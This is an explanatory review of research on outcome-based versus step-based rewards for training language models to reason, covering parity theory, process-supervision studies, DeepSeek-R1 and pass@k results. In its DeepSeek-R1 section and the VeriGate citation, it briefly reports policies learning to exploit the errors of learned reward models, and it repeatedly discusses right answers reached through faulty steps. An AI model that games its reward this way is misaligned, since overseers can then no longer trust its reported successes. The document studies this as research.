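- In audio reasoning, *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO.
- *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that the median response of two language models got shorter. Early responses were often repetitive and used up the token limit before reaching an answer.
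- *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found growth even on problems that the model already solved every time, and *Ring-Zero* (2026) found the same on simple questions.

The first two cases fit a more general form of the doubling rule, in which each round multiplies the odds of one kind of response by the ratio of its accuracy to that of the alternative. This rule gives no reason for long responses to become more common if they run out of tokens or if short ones succeed just as often. It also doesn't explain the third finding, because the ratio is 1 on a problem that the model always solves.

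*Anti-Length Shift* suggests that the habit spreads from hard problems. Words such as "wait" and "however" become more common everywhere, and each tends to start another stretch of reasoning. *Ring-Zero* attributes the growth to a loss summed over tokens, which gives long responses more weight. That can't fully explain the growth on parity, because the GRPO objective in the parity study divides each response's loss by its length, and responses still grew.

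Longer responses aren't always better, either. *LSPO* (2025) cites two studies in which wrong responses were longer on average than correct ones. Such averages mix easy and hard problems, and models write more on the hard ones. They don't show whether a longer response to the same problem is more likely to be right, which determines whether training pushes toward longer or shorter responses.

### Rare steps and missing steps

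In the parity and multiplication experiments, the outcome reward amplified steps that the model had already learned from the data. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning appeared to do more. On easy puzzles it reinforced correct moves the model already preferred, but on hard ones it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent. Repeated doubling could also produce this, since 19 rounds take a response from one in a million to one in three. A move that seems absent in a few hundred samples may still occur often enough for reinforcement learning to amplify it.

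*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) challenges the view that reinforcement learning only selects among abilities a model already has. In one experiment, a language model had to produce a particular string, and rewarding it for how close it came, instead of only for success, radically changed the course of learning. But such a reward gives credit for partial progress, which a check of the final answer doesn't.

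The worked solutions in the parity data also all follow one format. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained a transformer on parities of 100 bits, with the steps either in one fixed order or in a different random order for each example. The number of examples needed hardly depended on the size of the hidden subset when the order was fixed, but grew almost linearly with it when the orders were random. Solutions on the internet come from many authors, so a model may learn less from them than from the same number of solutions from one source.

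If the data contain no worked solutions, p starts at zero, and doubling it leaves it at zero. A model that guessed the running products of a 50-bit parity at random would write a fully correct chain about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

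## Reinforcement learning from outcomes with no worked solutions

A model trained without worked solutions may still be able to perform every operation a solution needs. It may be able to multiply two bits, for example, but not to pick which bits to multiply. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, ask when checking the final answer is enough for such a model to learn the right sequence of operations.

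### Choosing among known skills

In their setting, the model writes a chain of S tokens using a fixed list of skills (they call them tasks), each of which turns the text so far into the next token. At every step the model picks a skill with some probability, and training changes only these probabilities. Some sequence of skills gives an accepted answer to every question, and the learner has to find it.

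Training uses a simplified form of REINFORCE that, like STaR, learns only from chains the checker accepts. Suppose the model picks a certain skill at a certain step with probability p, and that skill appears at that step in a share q of the accepted chains. The average update changes the skill's score in proportion to q − p, so the score rises if the skill is more common among accepted chains than among all attempts.

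By Bayes' rule, this happens exactly when picking the skill raises the chance of success. The task-advantage ratio measures the effect:

ρ = P(success if the model picks the skill) / P(success if it doesn't).

Theorem 5.2 rewrites q − p as q(1 − p)(1 − 1/ρ). Training therefore reinforces a skill when ρ is above 1 and suppresses it when ρ is below 1. The factors q and 1 − p affect only the speed. If p is 0.5 and the chain succeeds 30% of the time with the skill and 20% without it, then ρ is 1.5, q is 0.6 and the update is proportional to 0.1.

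The formula has no term for whether the step is correct, so training reinforces any step that helps the model as it currently behaves, even if it is wrong.

### When every correct step helps

Theorem 5.4 covers the favourable case. It assumes that at every step the correct skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every other skill has a ratio below 1. This must hold for all models that are at least as likely as the starting model to pick the correct skill at each step. The success rate then reaches 1 − ε after a number of updates of order

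(1 + 1/α) · S² · log(S/m) / m²,

where m is the smaller of ε and the lowest starting probability of a correct skill.

The S² is the product of two factors of S. First, the failure rates of the steps add up, so each step may fail with probability at most about ε/S, and near that point the factor 1 − p in the update is also about ε/S. Second, the proof needs a learning rate proportional to ε/S so that sampling noise can't undo earlier progress. The constants are too large for predicting training times. For 50 steps, ε = 0.1, α = 1 and a starting probability of one half, the proof's settings require about 300 million updates.

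Barzilai and colleagues give a class of problems that meets the assumption. Each wrong step multiplies the chance of acceptance by some λ between 0 and 1, which is above 0 because the model sometimes recovers from a mistake. The correct skill then has a ratio of 1/λ, however long the chain is. In their simulations, the number of updates needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly as S².

This count leaves out the rejected attempts, which can be nearly all of them. With 50 steps, λ = 0.5 and a model that picks the correct skill half the time, each step multiplies the average success rate by 0.75. About one attempt in 1.8 million then succeeds, so collecting 256 accepted chains requires around 450 million attempts. With λ = 0.9, one attempt in 13 succeeds, but the ratio is only 1.11. The number of attempts can therefore grow exponentially with chain length even though the bound on updates is quadratic.

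In an example from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a model that solves each of five sub-problems 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time, so it would most likely fail all 128 attempts. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a controlled study in which outcome rewards worked best on problems that the model solved only some of the time.

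### Parity

With parity, success is common but gives almost no information about which steps were correct. In Barzilai and colleagues' version, the model reads d bits from left to right and keeps a running product that starts at 1. At each bit, it either multiplies the product by that bit or copies the product unchanged. It should multiply only if the bit belongs to the hidden subset. The base model chooses each option with probability one half.

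If all d choices are correct, the answer is always right. If any choice is wrong, the chain computes the parity of a different subset, which agrees with the target on half of all inputs. The success rate is therefore

½ + ½ · (the chance that all d choices are correct).

If the model chooses correctly at a given step, the other d − 1 choices are also correct with probability 2^−(d−1), so the success rate is ½(1 + 2^−(d−1)). If it chooses wrongly at that step, the success rate is exactly ½. The ratio of the two rates is 1 + 2^−(d−1), so α is 2^−(d−1).

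At 32 bits, α is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The correct choice appears in slightly more than half of accepted chains, with an excess of about one in nine billion. This excess would match the sampling noise only after roughly 10¹⁹ accepted chains. Testing all 4.3 billion subsets directly would take far less computation.

A better base model changes the picture, because α equals the chance that the other 31 choices are all correct:

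| Chance of the correct choice at each other step | α at 32 bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0000000005 |
| 0.7 | 0.000016 |
| 0.9 | 0.038 |
| 0.99 | 0.73 |

Barzilai and colleagues doubt that exponentially small advantages are common when language models reason, since a wrong step usually makes a correct answer less likely. That seems plausible for most mathematics, but it is less obvious for questions with few possible answers, where faulty reasoning often still reaches the correct answer.

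The parity case is hard but isn't a trap, because ρ stays above 1 for every correct choice. *RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign* (Rubin and Ringel, 2026) studies a related setting in which the model needn't have the right skills. The model writes one token per input element and can learn any rule that maps the current element and its previous token to its next token. The reward depends only on the last token. Rubin and Ringel prove that if each position has its own rule and the inputs are uncorrelated, only the best combinations of rules are local maxima of the reward.

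When a model computes the parity of all the bits in steps, each step can be given a score between −1 and 1 for how closely it multiplies its inputs: 1 for the exact product, −1 for its opposite and 0 for copying. The success rate is ½ plus half the product of all the scores. Whenever it is below 100%, some small change to the scores increases it. But if 32 steps each have a score of 0.1, the product is 10⁻³², so small changes to the scores have almost no effect on the reward.

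Scores of −1 also cancel in pairs, so a model can write the opposite of every running product except the last and still get the final answer right every time.

In Rubin and Ringel's numerical tests, improving the policy step by step failed even with exact gradients. A random search over deterministic rules succeeded without a curriculum because it could drift between rules with equal reward. Step-by-step improvement matched the random search when parts of the policy were reset at random, or when a strong bonus kept its choices random. With that bonus and a curriculum, a transformer trained from scratch on last-token rewards learned to multiply sequences of group elements. Rubin and Ringel did find suboptimal local maxima when the same rule had to serve every position or when the inputs were correlated.

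### A trap with two symbols

Barzilai and colleagues construct a small problem in which outcome rewards mislead the model. The question is the symbol 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two symbols. One of its two skills always writes 1, and the other always writes 2. The checker accepts 1, 1 for both questions, but accepts 2, 2 only when the question is 1. The first skill is therefore always correct, and the second is correct half the time.

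Let p be the probability of writing 1, the same at both steps. If the model writes 1 at one step, it succeeds when it also writes 1 at the other, with probability p. If it writes 2, it succeeds when it writes 2 again and the question happens to be 1, with probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for writing 1 is

ρ = p / ((1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 − p),

which is above 1 exactly when p is above 1/3. Each update moves p further from 1/3 on whichever side it started. Barzilai and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large batches, the success rate goes to 100% if p starts above 1/3 and to 50% if it starts below. Simulations with batches of 256 agreed.

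| Starting p | Ratio for writing 1 | Success rate at the start | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 41.5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 33.5% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1.33 | 34% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 3.00 | 44% | 100% |

The model that starts at p = 0.1 succeeds more often at first than the one that starts at 0.4, but it ends up worse. The success rate is p² + ½(1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 1/3, so training lowers p from 0.1 towards 0 and raises it from 0.4 towards 1. Once the model always writes 2, changing either symbol alone cuts the success rate from one half to zero.

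The threshold for greedy decoding was also one third in the parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, but there reinforcement learning made rare worked solutions more common until their share passed that threshold.

The trap depends on how accepted chains are collected. Barzilai and colleagues write that they resample answers to each question until the checker accepts one. If they did exactly that, half of the accepted chains would answer question 2, for which the checker accepts only 1, 1. The symbol 1 would then always be more common among accepted chains than among all attempts, and p would rise to 1 from any starting value above zero. In their proof, they instead pool all accepted chains, so questions that the model rarely gets right rarely appear in the training data. Ordinary REINFORCE has the same effect, because a failed attempt with reward zero does not update the model. The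 trap therefore occurs with the usual method, but not with the procedure as they describe it.

It also disappears if the model can read the question before choosing. Only the sequence 1, 1 earns a reward on question 2, so the model would learn to use it on that question, and either answer is accepted on question 1. In this framework, the probability of each skill depends on the position in the chain and not on the question's text, so one sequence of skills has to work for all questions. Real models choose their next step after reading the problem, and this difference may matter more than any of the stated assumptions.

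### Fixed skills, distinct skills and accepted chains

Some evidence supports the assumption that training doesn't change the skills themselves. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports tests of a language model, early and late in reinforcement learning, on arithmetic problems with several valid solutions. Training made the model less likely to begin alternative solutions but didn't damage its ability to carry them out. When the researchers inserted a minimal opening into the model's own failed attempts, it completed 17.6% of them correctly.

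*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* attributes gains on long problems to improvement in the individual steps, and warns that training for an overall reward can also make particular skills worse. A framework that treats skills as fixed cannot account for either effect. Raising the success rate on each of five steps from 30% to 80% raises the success rate on the whole problem from 0.24% to 33%, with no change in how the model combines the steps.

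Barzilai and colleagues also assume that no two skills write the same token from the same text. Their parity example violates this assumption, because multiplying by +1 and copying give the same result. They point out that the assumption can always be met by having each token also record which skill produced it. In ordinary text, a 4 may come from 2 + 2 or from 2 × 2, and an update that makes the 4 more likely could strengthen either skill.

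Assuming that training uses only accepted chains is a milder simplification. If failed attempts stay in the batch with reward zero, or if training subtracts a constant baseline from every reward, the average update keeps its direction, so the ratio still determines which skills improve. But the update shrinks in proportion to the success rate. At one success in 1.8 million attempts, it is 1.8 million times smaller than with accepted chains alone.

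GRPO has a related problem. It scores each response relative to others for the same question, so it can stall on hard problems where most responses get the same reward (*VeriGate*, 2026).

### Coverage by the base model

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) reaches a similar limit without assuming anything about skills. It treats each response as a single choice and defines the coverage coefficient as the largest ratio, over all responses, of the best policy's probability of giving a response to the base model's. If the best policy nearly always gives a response that the base model gives once in a million attempts, the coefficient is about a million. The coefficient is roughly the number of samples the base model needs to produce a good response by chance.

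Their learner can sample from the base model, or from any version of it that reweights responses according to d numerical features, and the cost is the number of samples. Theorem 2.1 states that the learner must either check at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of at least the order of the smallest of

C, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2),

where C is the allowed coverage coefficient and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the base model. The proof hides one good response among the rest. The learner can look for a reweighting that favours it, which takes exponentially many tries in the number of features, or it can sample from the base model until the response appears.

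The penalty also limits how much the optimal policy for the penalized objective can raise a response's probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that policy can make no response more than about 22,000 times as likely as under the base model. A correct response with a base probability of one in a million therefore reaches a probability of only about 2%.

Poor coverage increases the number of samples needed to find a good response, but not the number of answers that need to be checked. An earlier algorithm needs only on the order of d²/ε² checks whatever the coverage, though nobody knows how to run it efficiently. SpannerSampling, from Foster and colleagues, also uses few checks, and the number of samples it needs is polynomial in the coverage coefficient. It samples many pairs of responses from the base model and requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ in a direction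 it hasn't yet explored.

A learner can do better if it can explore token by token. If the base model gets each step of a 50-step chain right half the time, the coverage factor is about 10¹⁵ for whole responses but only 2 for single steps. (The ratio in Jia and colleagues' bound for recorded chains plays a similar role.) Foster and colleagues prove that the smaller factor can be enough when the best policy has a suitable token-by-token form in terms of the known features. That is a strong condition. For a parity over a hidden subset of 16 out of 32 bits, a fixed list of features would need about 601 million entries to express every candidate exactly.

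### Rare hard steps

Some steps in an argument are harder than others. In *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025) model reasoning as a random walk between statements, which form K clusters of about M each. Steps within a cluster are easy, like rearranging an equation. Steps between clusters are hard, like applying the right theorem, and have a small probability, of order ε. The process is metastable, meaning it stays in one cluster for a long time before jumping to another.

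The expected time to reach a goal that requires about K hard steps is provably of order KM/ε, up to logarithmic factors, where M is the number of statements in each cluster. The walk spends only about 1/M of its time at statements from which a hard step is possible, takes the step there with probability about ε, and has to do this about K times. For 10 clusters of 100 statements and ε of one in a million, that is about a billion steps.

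Kim and colleagues run several walks from the same starting point until they have covered the cluster, then record any step that leaves the explored area. Making every unlikely step more likely wouldn't help, since many unlikely steps stay within a cluster. Policy-gradient training on the recorded steps raises ε to nearly the largest value the theory allows and hardly changes the model otherwise. The whole search takes about as long as solving a single problem without it.

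This reward reinforces individual steps that lead somewhere new, without checking answers. That makes it closer to step feedback than to an outcome reward, although nobody has to label the steps. The goal is also known in advance, as in a proof, so the result is about finding a path to it, not working out an unknown answer.

For problems whose answer is unknown, Kim and colleagues attach an operation to each hard step and ask for the result of applying them in order. This is easy for a learner that can explore the whole graph of statements. But a learner that sees only one valid path and its immediate surroundings can't do noticeably better than chance in polynomially many gradient queries, because it can't distinguish hard steps from unlikely easy ones in the part of the graph it sees. Like the hardness proofs for parity, the proof is limited by its use of a gradient oracle with worst-case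 errors.

### Hardness results from 2026

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that outcome-based RL can succeed or fail on the same task, depending on the training data. The input lists the links of two chains of n points each and gives a starting point on one of them. The model outputs points one at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns the reward if that chain contains the starting point.

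If enough training examples start near the end of a chain, policy-gradient training teaches a one-layer linear transformer, in polynomial time, to follow the chain link by link. The trained model then works from any starting point, including points farther from the end than any in training. Without such examples, the model's behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training.

A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that at each step the model follows the correct link with probability 0.1 and otherwise jumps to a random point, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If it starts s steps from the end, its success rate is ½(1 + 0.1ˢ). This is 55% for one step, but for ten steps it exceeds 50% by less than one in ten billion. The formula has the same form as the one for parity, and short problems help for the same reason that short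 compositions did in supervised training.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also show that a model can wander back and forth on the correct chain for arbitrarily long and still earn nearly full reward. In training, the model nevertheless learned the direct route, which the reward alone doesn't favour. The positive theorem relies on several simplifying assumptions, including that the model writes only points. Their experiments suggest the main effects persist without these assumptions.

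Supervised training before reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily help either. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a task in which every step is a parity of three bits. Supervised training isn't expected to learn these parities from a number of examples roughly proportional to the input length, and reinforcement learning then almost never finds a complete valid answer to reward. Revealing part of the solution makes the next step a parity of two unknown bits, which the model can learn from the same number of examples, but this requires having the solution.

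*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) compares outcome rewards with a reward for the longest correct prefix, on a tree with two choices at every step and one correct path. A model that starts by guessing reaches the end of a 20-step path, and earns the outcome reward, about once in a million attempts. The prefix reward already distinguishes a correct first choice, which the model makes on half its attempts, from a wrong one.

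*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that learning one reused threshold rule from answers alone is hard if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. This is the broadest of these negative results, though it isn't about reinforcement learning. Joshi and colleagues needed a stronger assumption to prove hardness because the size of their construction grows exponentially with the depth of the simulated circuit.

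The result also applies to outcome rewards. Anyone who has the correct answers can compute the rewards by checking the model's answers against them, so if a reinforcement learner could learn the rule efficiently with no prior knowledge of it, the rule could also be learned efficiently from answers alone. The argument doesn't cover a base model that already knows something about the rule.

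## Step and outcome feedback in full-size language models

The hardness results for outcome rewards don't cover models already trained on many worked solutions, so we can't use them to predict whether the same gaps will appear in large language models.

Researchers have looked for these gaps since 2022, but they have used step feedback in different ways. A model can learn to imitate worked solutions token by token, the kind of step supervision used in the parity experiments, or it can train on a reward for each step. A separate network can also learn to judge steps and pick the best of many finished solutions, which leaves the model that writes them unchanged. A gain from one of these methods is weak evidence that the others would help.

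### Grade-school problems in 2022

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these uses on GSM8K with a pretrained 70-billion-parameter model. One version imitated the worked solutions in the dataset. Another was given only five worked solutions, in its prompt, and then trained on outcomes with STaR, which keeps only the model's successful attempts. This training ran for up to five rounds, with 96 attempts per problem in each round.

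At test time, each version again wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer. The version trained by imitation got 22.3% of answers wrong, and the version trained on outcomes got 23.5% wrong. Outcome training needed labels of only one to four tokens per question, while a worked solution takes hundreds.

The two versions differed more in their reasoning. Human raters checked 200 solutions with the right final answer from each method. They found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the solutions after imitation and 19.8% after outcome training. In one example, the model correctly found that someone uses 6 face masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the number to get the right total for two days.

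The gap of 8.4 points is about 2.3 times its sampling error, but the raters often disagreed. The figures are 4.8% and 7.9% if an error counts only when both raters see it, and 18.0% and 31.7% if one rater is enough.

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which are networks that score solutions. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer will be right, while a step reward model learns from human labels to predict whether the steps so far are correct. The team used the scores to choose among the 96 solutions and, in some runs, as the reward in reinforcement learning.

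| Training | Basis for choosing among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcomes | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcomes | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Scores of an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
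| Imitation, then scores of an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then scores of a step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The outcome reward model did about as well as the step reward model, though it was trained without step labels. Its predictions after each step matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels it was trained on 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for the network than working out the answer itself. This is possible in school mathematics because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but they warn that it may not hold in other domains. The step reward model also had only 1,560 labelled solutions and started from the outcome reward model's weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of feedback.

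*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same effect. It trains a verifier, a model that judges solutions, and rewards it only when its verdict on the whole solution is right. The verifier writes out its reasoning before giving the verdict, and it reportedly gets better at judging single steps as a by-product. The argument holds only if the steps determine the outcome and the verifier can't reach the right verdict without its written reasoning.

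### Choosing among finished solutions

A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) found a clear advantage for step feedback on MATH in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A version of GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions per problem, a reward model picked one, and a program checked its final answer. They did no reinforcement learning, so step feedback never changed the model that wrote the solutions.

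People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first wrong step in each solution. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, clearly more than an outcome reward model trained on many more solutions. On 234 problems from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, the step reward model was right on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

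Lightman and colleagues explain the advantage by credit assignment, the problem of working out which step caused a failure. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more solution failed is worth little. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. Only 1.2% of solutions are then right throughout, and the outcome label carries about 0.09 bits of information on average. The position of the first error, if there is one, carries about 3.6 bits, or 40 times as much. The labelled data show a similar imbalance. Only 14% of the labelled solutions ended correctly, but 73% of the labelled steps were correct. (These proportions partly reflect the selection, since the researchers mostly showed the labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers.)

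The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions, using their large step reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels beat outcome labels for every amount of data they tried. Outcome labels also worked better when they came from the large reward model than from checking the final answer, because a solution can pass that check by reaching the right answer through wrong reasoning.

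"Let's Verify Step by Step" suggests that scale explains why its results differ from those of Uesato and colleagues. In its experiments too, a small amount of step feedback worked about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback, and step feedback did better only as its amount grew.

The result concerns a different learning problem from the parity theorems, because the reward model has to recognize a correct solution, while a network trained on parity has to produce one. Better recognition helps only if a correct solution is among the samples. On one trigonometry problem in the paper, GPT-4 succeeded in 0.1% of its attempts, and the reward model found a valid solution among 1,860 attempts.

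### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-documented case of large gains from outcome rewards. The company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained base model with 671 billion parameters, without first having it imitate worked solutions. One reward came from a program that checked final answers in mathematics and ran tests on code. A second encouraged the model to put its reasoning between fixed markers. Neither depended on whether the reasoning was correct.

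During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each of the 10,400 training updates used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The starting rate matters because a model that solves a problem on 15.6% of its attempts gets at least one of 16 right 93% of the time, so there is usually a correct attempt to reinforce.

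DeepSeek also tried step reward models and gives three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels don't scale.
- The policy learns to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this costs computing power and complicates the process.

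DeepSeek gives no numbers for these trials and says its failures don't show that the approach can't work. It found step reward models useful for ranking finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs.

The third reason applies equally to learned outcome reward models, and DeepSeek avoided those as well for reasoning tasks. It was therefore choosing between a learned reward model and a fixed rule, and a fixed rule is easy to write only for the final answer. *VeriGate* also warns that policies can exploit the systematic errors of step reward models, though it says these models speed up learning. Uesato and colleagues did not have this problem, but their reinforcement learning lasted five rounds, which gives a policy much less opportunity to find a reward model's weaknesses than 10,400 updates do.

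Imitation remained useful for training smaller models. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, the successor of R1-Zero. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6% on AIME 2024 after this fine-tuning, while a Qwen2.5 model of the same size reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 updates of outcome-based reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that good steps help a smaller model, but it doesn't rule out producing such steps with outcome rewards, because R1's solutions came from a much larger model that had itself trained mainly on outcomes. The source and number of the worked solutions also matter. An early version of R1, trained on a few thousand examples in a conversational style, scored 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small dataset.

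Outcome rewards also failed on some base models. In early trials with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, responses grew longer and more repetitive while AIME accuracy hardly improved. DeepSeek attributes this to the models' limited capacity. But Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model of the smaller size, did learn from outcome rewards. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Size therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the pretraining data probably matters as well. This agrees with the theory of base-model quality, in which how hard learning is depends on how often the base model already finds good responses.

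### What outcome training adds to the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether outcome rewards let a model solve problems that its base model can't. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. This can rank models differently from ordinary accuracy (pass@1). For example, a model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 99.4%, while a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 60% on both.

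One study compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. It measured the share of problems a model solved at least once in k attempts. On every mathematics benchmark, the trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The pattern was the same for code, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests, and for problems with images, though the starting models in these two areas were mostly instruction-tuned.

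Yue and colleagues also followed one model through training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, nearly all the problems that a trained model could solve were ones its base model could also solve. They conclude that outcome training makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, and can also make it lose some of them.

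Both effects appear in the two-symbol problem of Barzilai and colleagues. The model that writes the symbol 1 with probability 0.1 answers question 2 correctly in 1% of attempts, so its pass@256 on that question is 92%. Training raises its average success rate, but the trained model never answers question 2 correctly.

Whether the base model "could already produce" a solution depends on k, however. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so for their curves they sampled a practical number, at most a thousand or so solutions per problem. Their results don't show whether reinforcement learning can bring out a solution that the base model writes once in a million attempts. Their check of whether the base model would plausibly write the trained model's responses used only two problems, with 16 responses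 from each model.

They also tried more attempts per problem during training and a higher sampling temperature at test time, but neither change closed the gap to the base model. They leave open whether much longer training would. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position for training with a curriculum. The theory gives some reason to expect a curriculum to help, since outcome rewards worked in Ran-Milo and colleagues' chain-following task only when some training problems were short.

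By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Worked steps from a stronger model can therefore teach a model solutions that its base model doesn't find in any practical number of attempts.

### Combining known skills

Outcome training may take a language model beyond its base model's abilities by combining two old skills to solve problems that neither solves alone. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (ICLR 2026) that language models "learn new skills in RL by composing old ones".

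*Select and Improve* (2026) tests chains of small algebra problems over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), where the model must carry each result into the next part. When the fine-tuning data included two-part chains, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large gains. When the data included no chains, the same reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve the individual parts. The paper describes this as being in tension with Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine basic skills it already has.

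A rough calculation shows how both results could be right. Suppose a model solves each part 90% of the time but carries a result correctly into the next part only 1% of the time. It then solves a two-part chain about once in 120 attempts and a five-part chain about once in 170 million. If a few worked examples raise the chance of carrying a result to 50%, it solves the five-part chain 3.7% of the time, which gives reinforcement learning enough successes to learn from. Whether reinforcement learning can teach composition without examples may therefore depend on how often the starting model combines the skills by chance, though neither result settles this.

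*OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored over 69% on problems that used one skill, but almost always failed on problems that needed two skills together. The training data deliberately excluded problems that combined the skills, so the model never received a reward for combining them, and the result doesn't directly contradict Yuan and colleagues. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds the same asymmetry. Training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, but training on single skills didn't reliably produce the combination.

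In one respect, this is the opposite of the parity experiments, where labels for separate steps made the whole task learnable. But those labels always appeared in sequence, so the network also practised using one result to compute the next. Isolated exercises teach the model correct skills without that practice.

### Correct answers with faulty steps

Uesato and colleagues still provide the best measurements of how often language models reach right answers through wrong steps. They tested a 2022 model on grade-school math problems and found that between 3.4% and 19.8% of the solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step, depending on how the model was trained and how it chose among its solutions.

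Yue and colleagues provide counts for newer models, but on a narrower question. They took the hardest problems a model could still solve, those with accuracy above 0 and below 5%, and read the solutions that reached the right answer. A problem passed if at least one of these solutions was sound.

| Problems | Base model: at least one sound solution | Trained model: at least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|
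| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Problems with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The totals are 36 of 39 for the base models and 34 of 39 for the trained ones, a difference far too small to show an effect of training. (The AIME count for the base model leaves out one ambiguous case.) The counts also aren't error rates, because a problem still passes if nine of its ten correct answers come from faulty reasoning.

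The check was necessary because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, so a high pass@k on this benchmark doesn't by itself show that a model can reason to the correct answer.

DeepSeek's benchmarks grade answers and test results, so they also leave open whether R1-Zero's intermediate steps are correct. Its accuracy on AIME is too high for guessing to explain, but a solution that isn't a guess can still contain a wrong step, as the solution about the face masks did.

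### Which results test the theory

Uesato and colleagues' outcome-trained model had a higher rate of faulty steps, as the theory predicts when the reward doesn't check the steps. The theory also predicts that outcome rewards only work if the base model sometimes succeeds. This fits the failure on chains without worked examples, and probably DeepSeek's failed runs on smaller models.

None of these studies found a gap like the one on parity, where training without the steps stays at chance. The final-answer error of Uesato and colleagues' two versions differed by only 1.2 points, and R1-Zero improved greatly without step labels. These results are consistent with the theory because school mathematics is unlike parity. A correct step in an algebra problem makes a correct answer more likely, which is the favourable case in Barzilai and colleagues' analysis. The 85% agreement between the outcome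 reward model and the human step labels is direct evidence that outcomes in this domain contain a good deal of information about steps.

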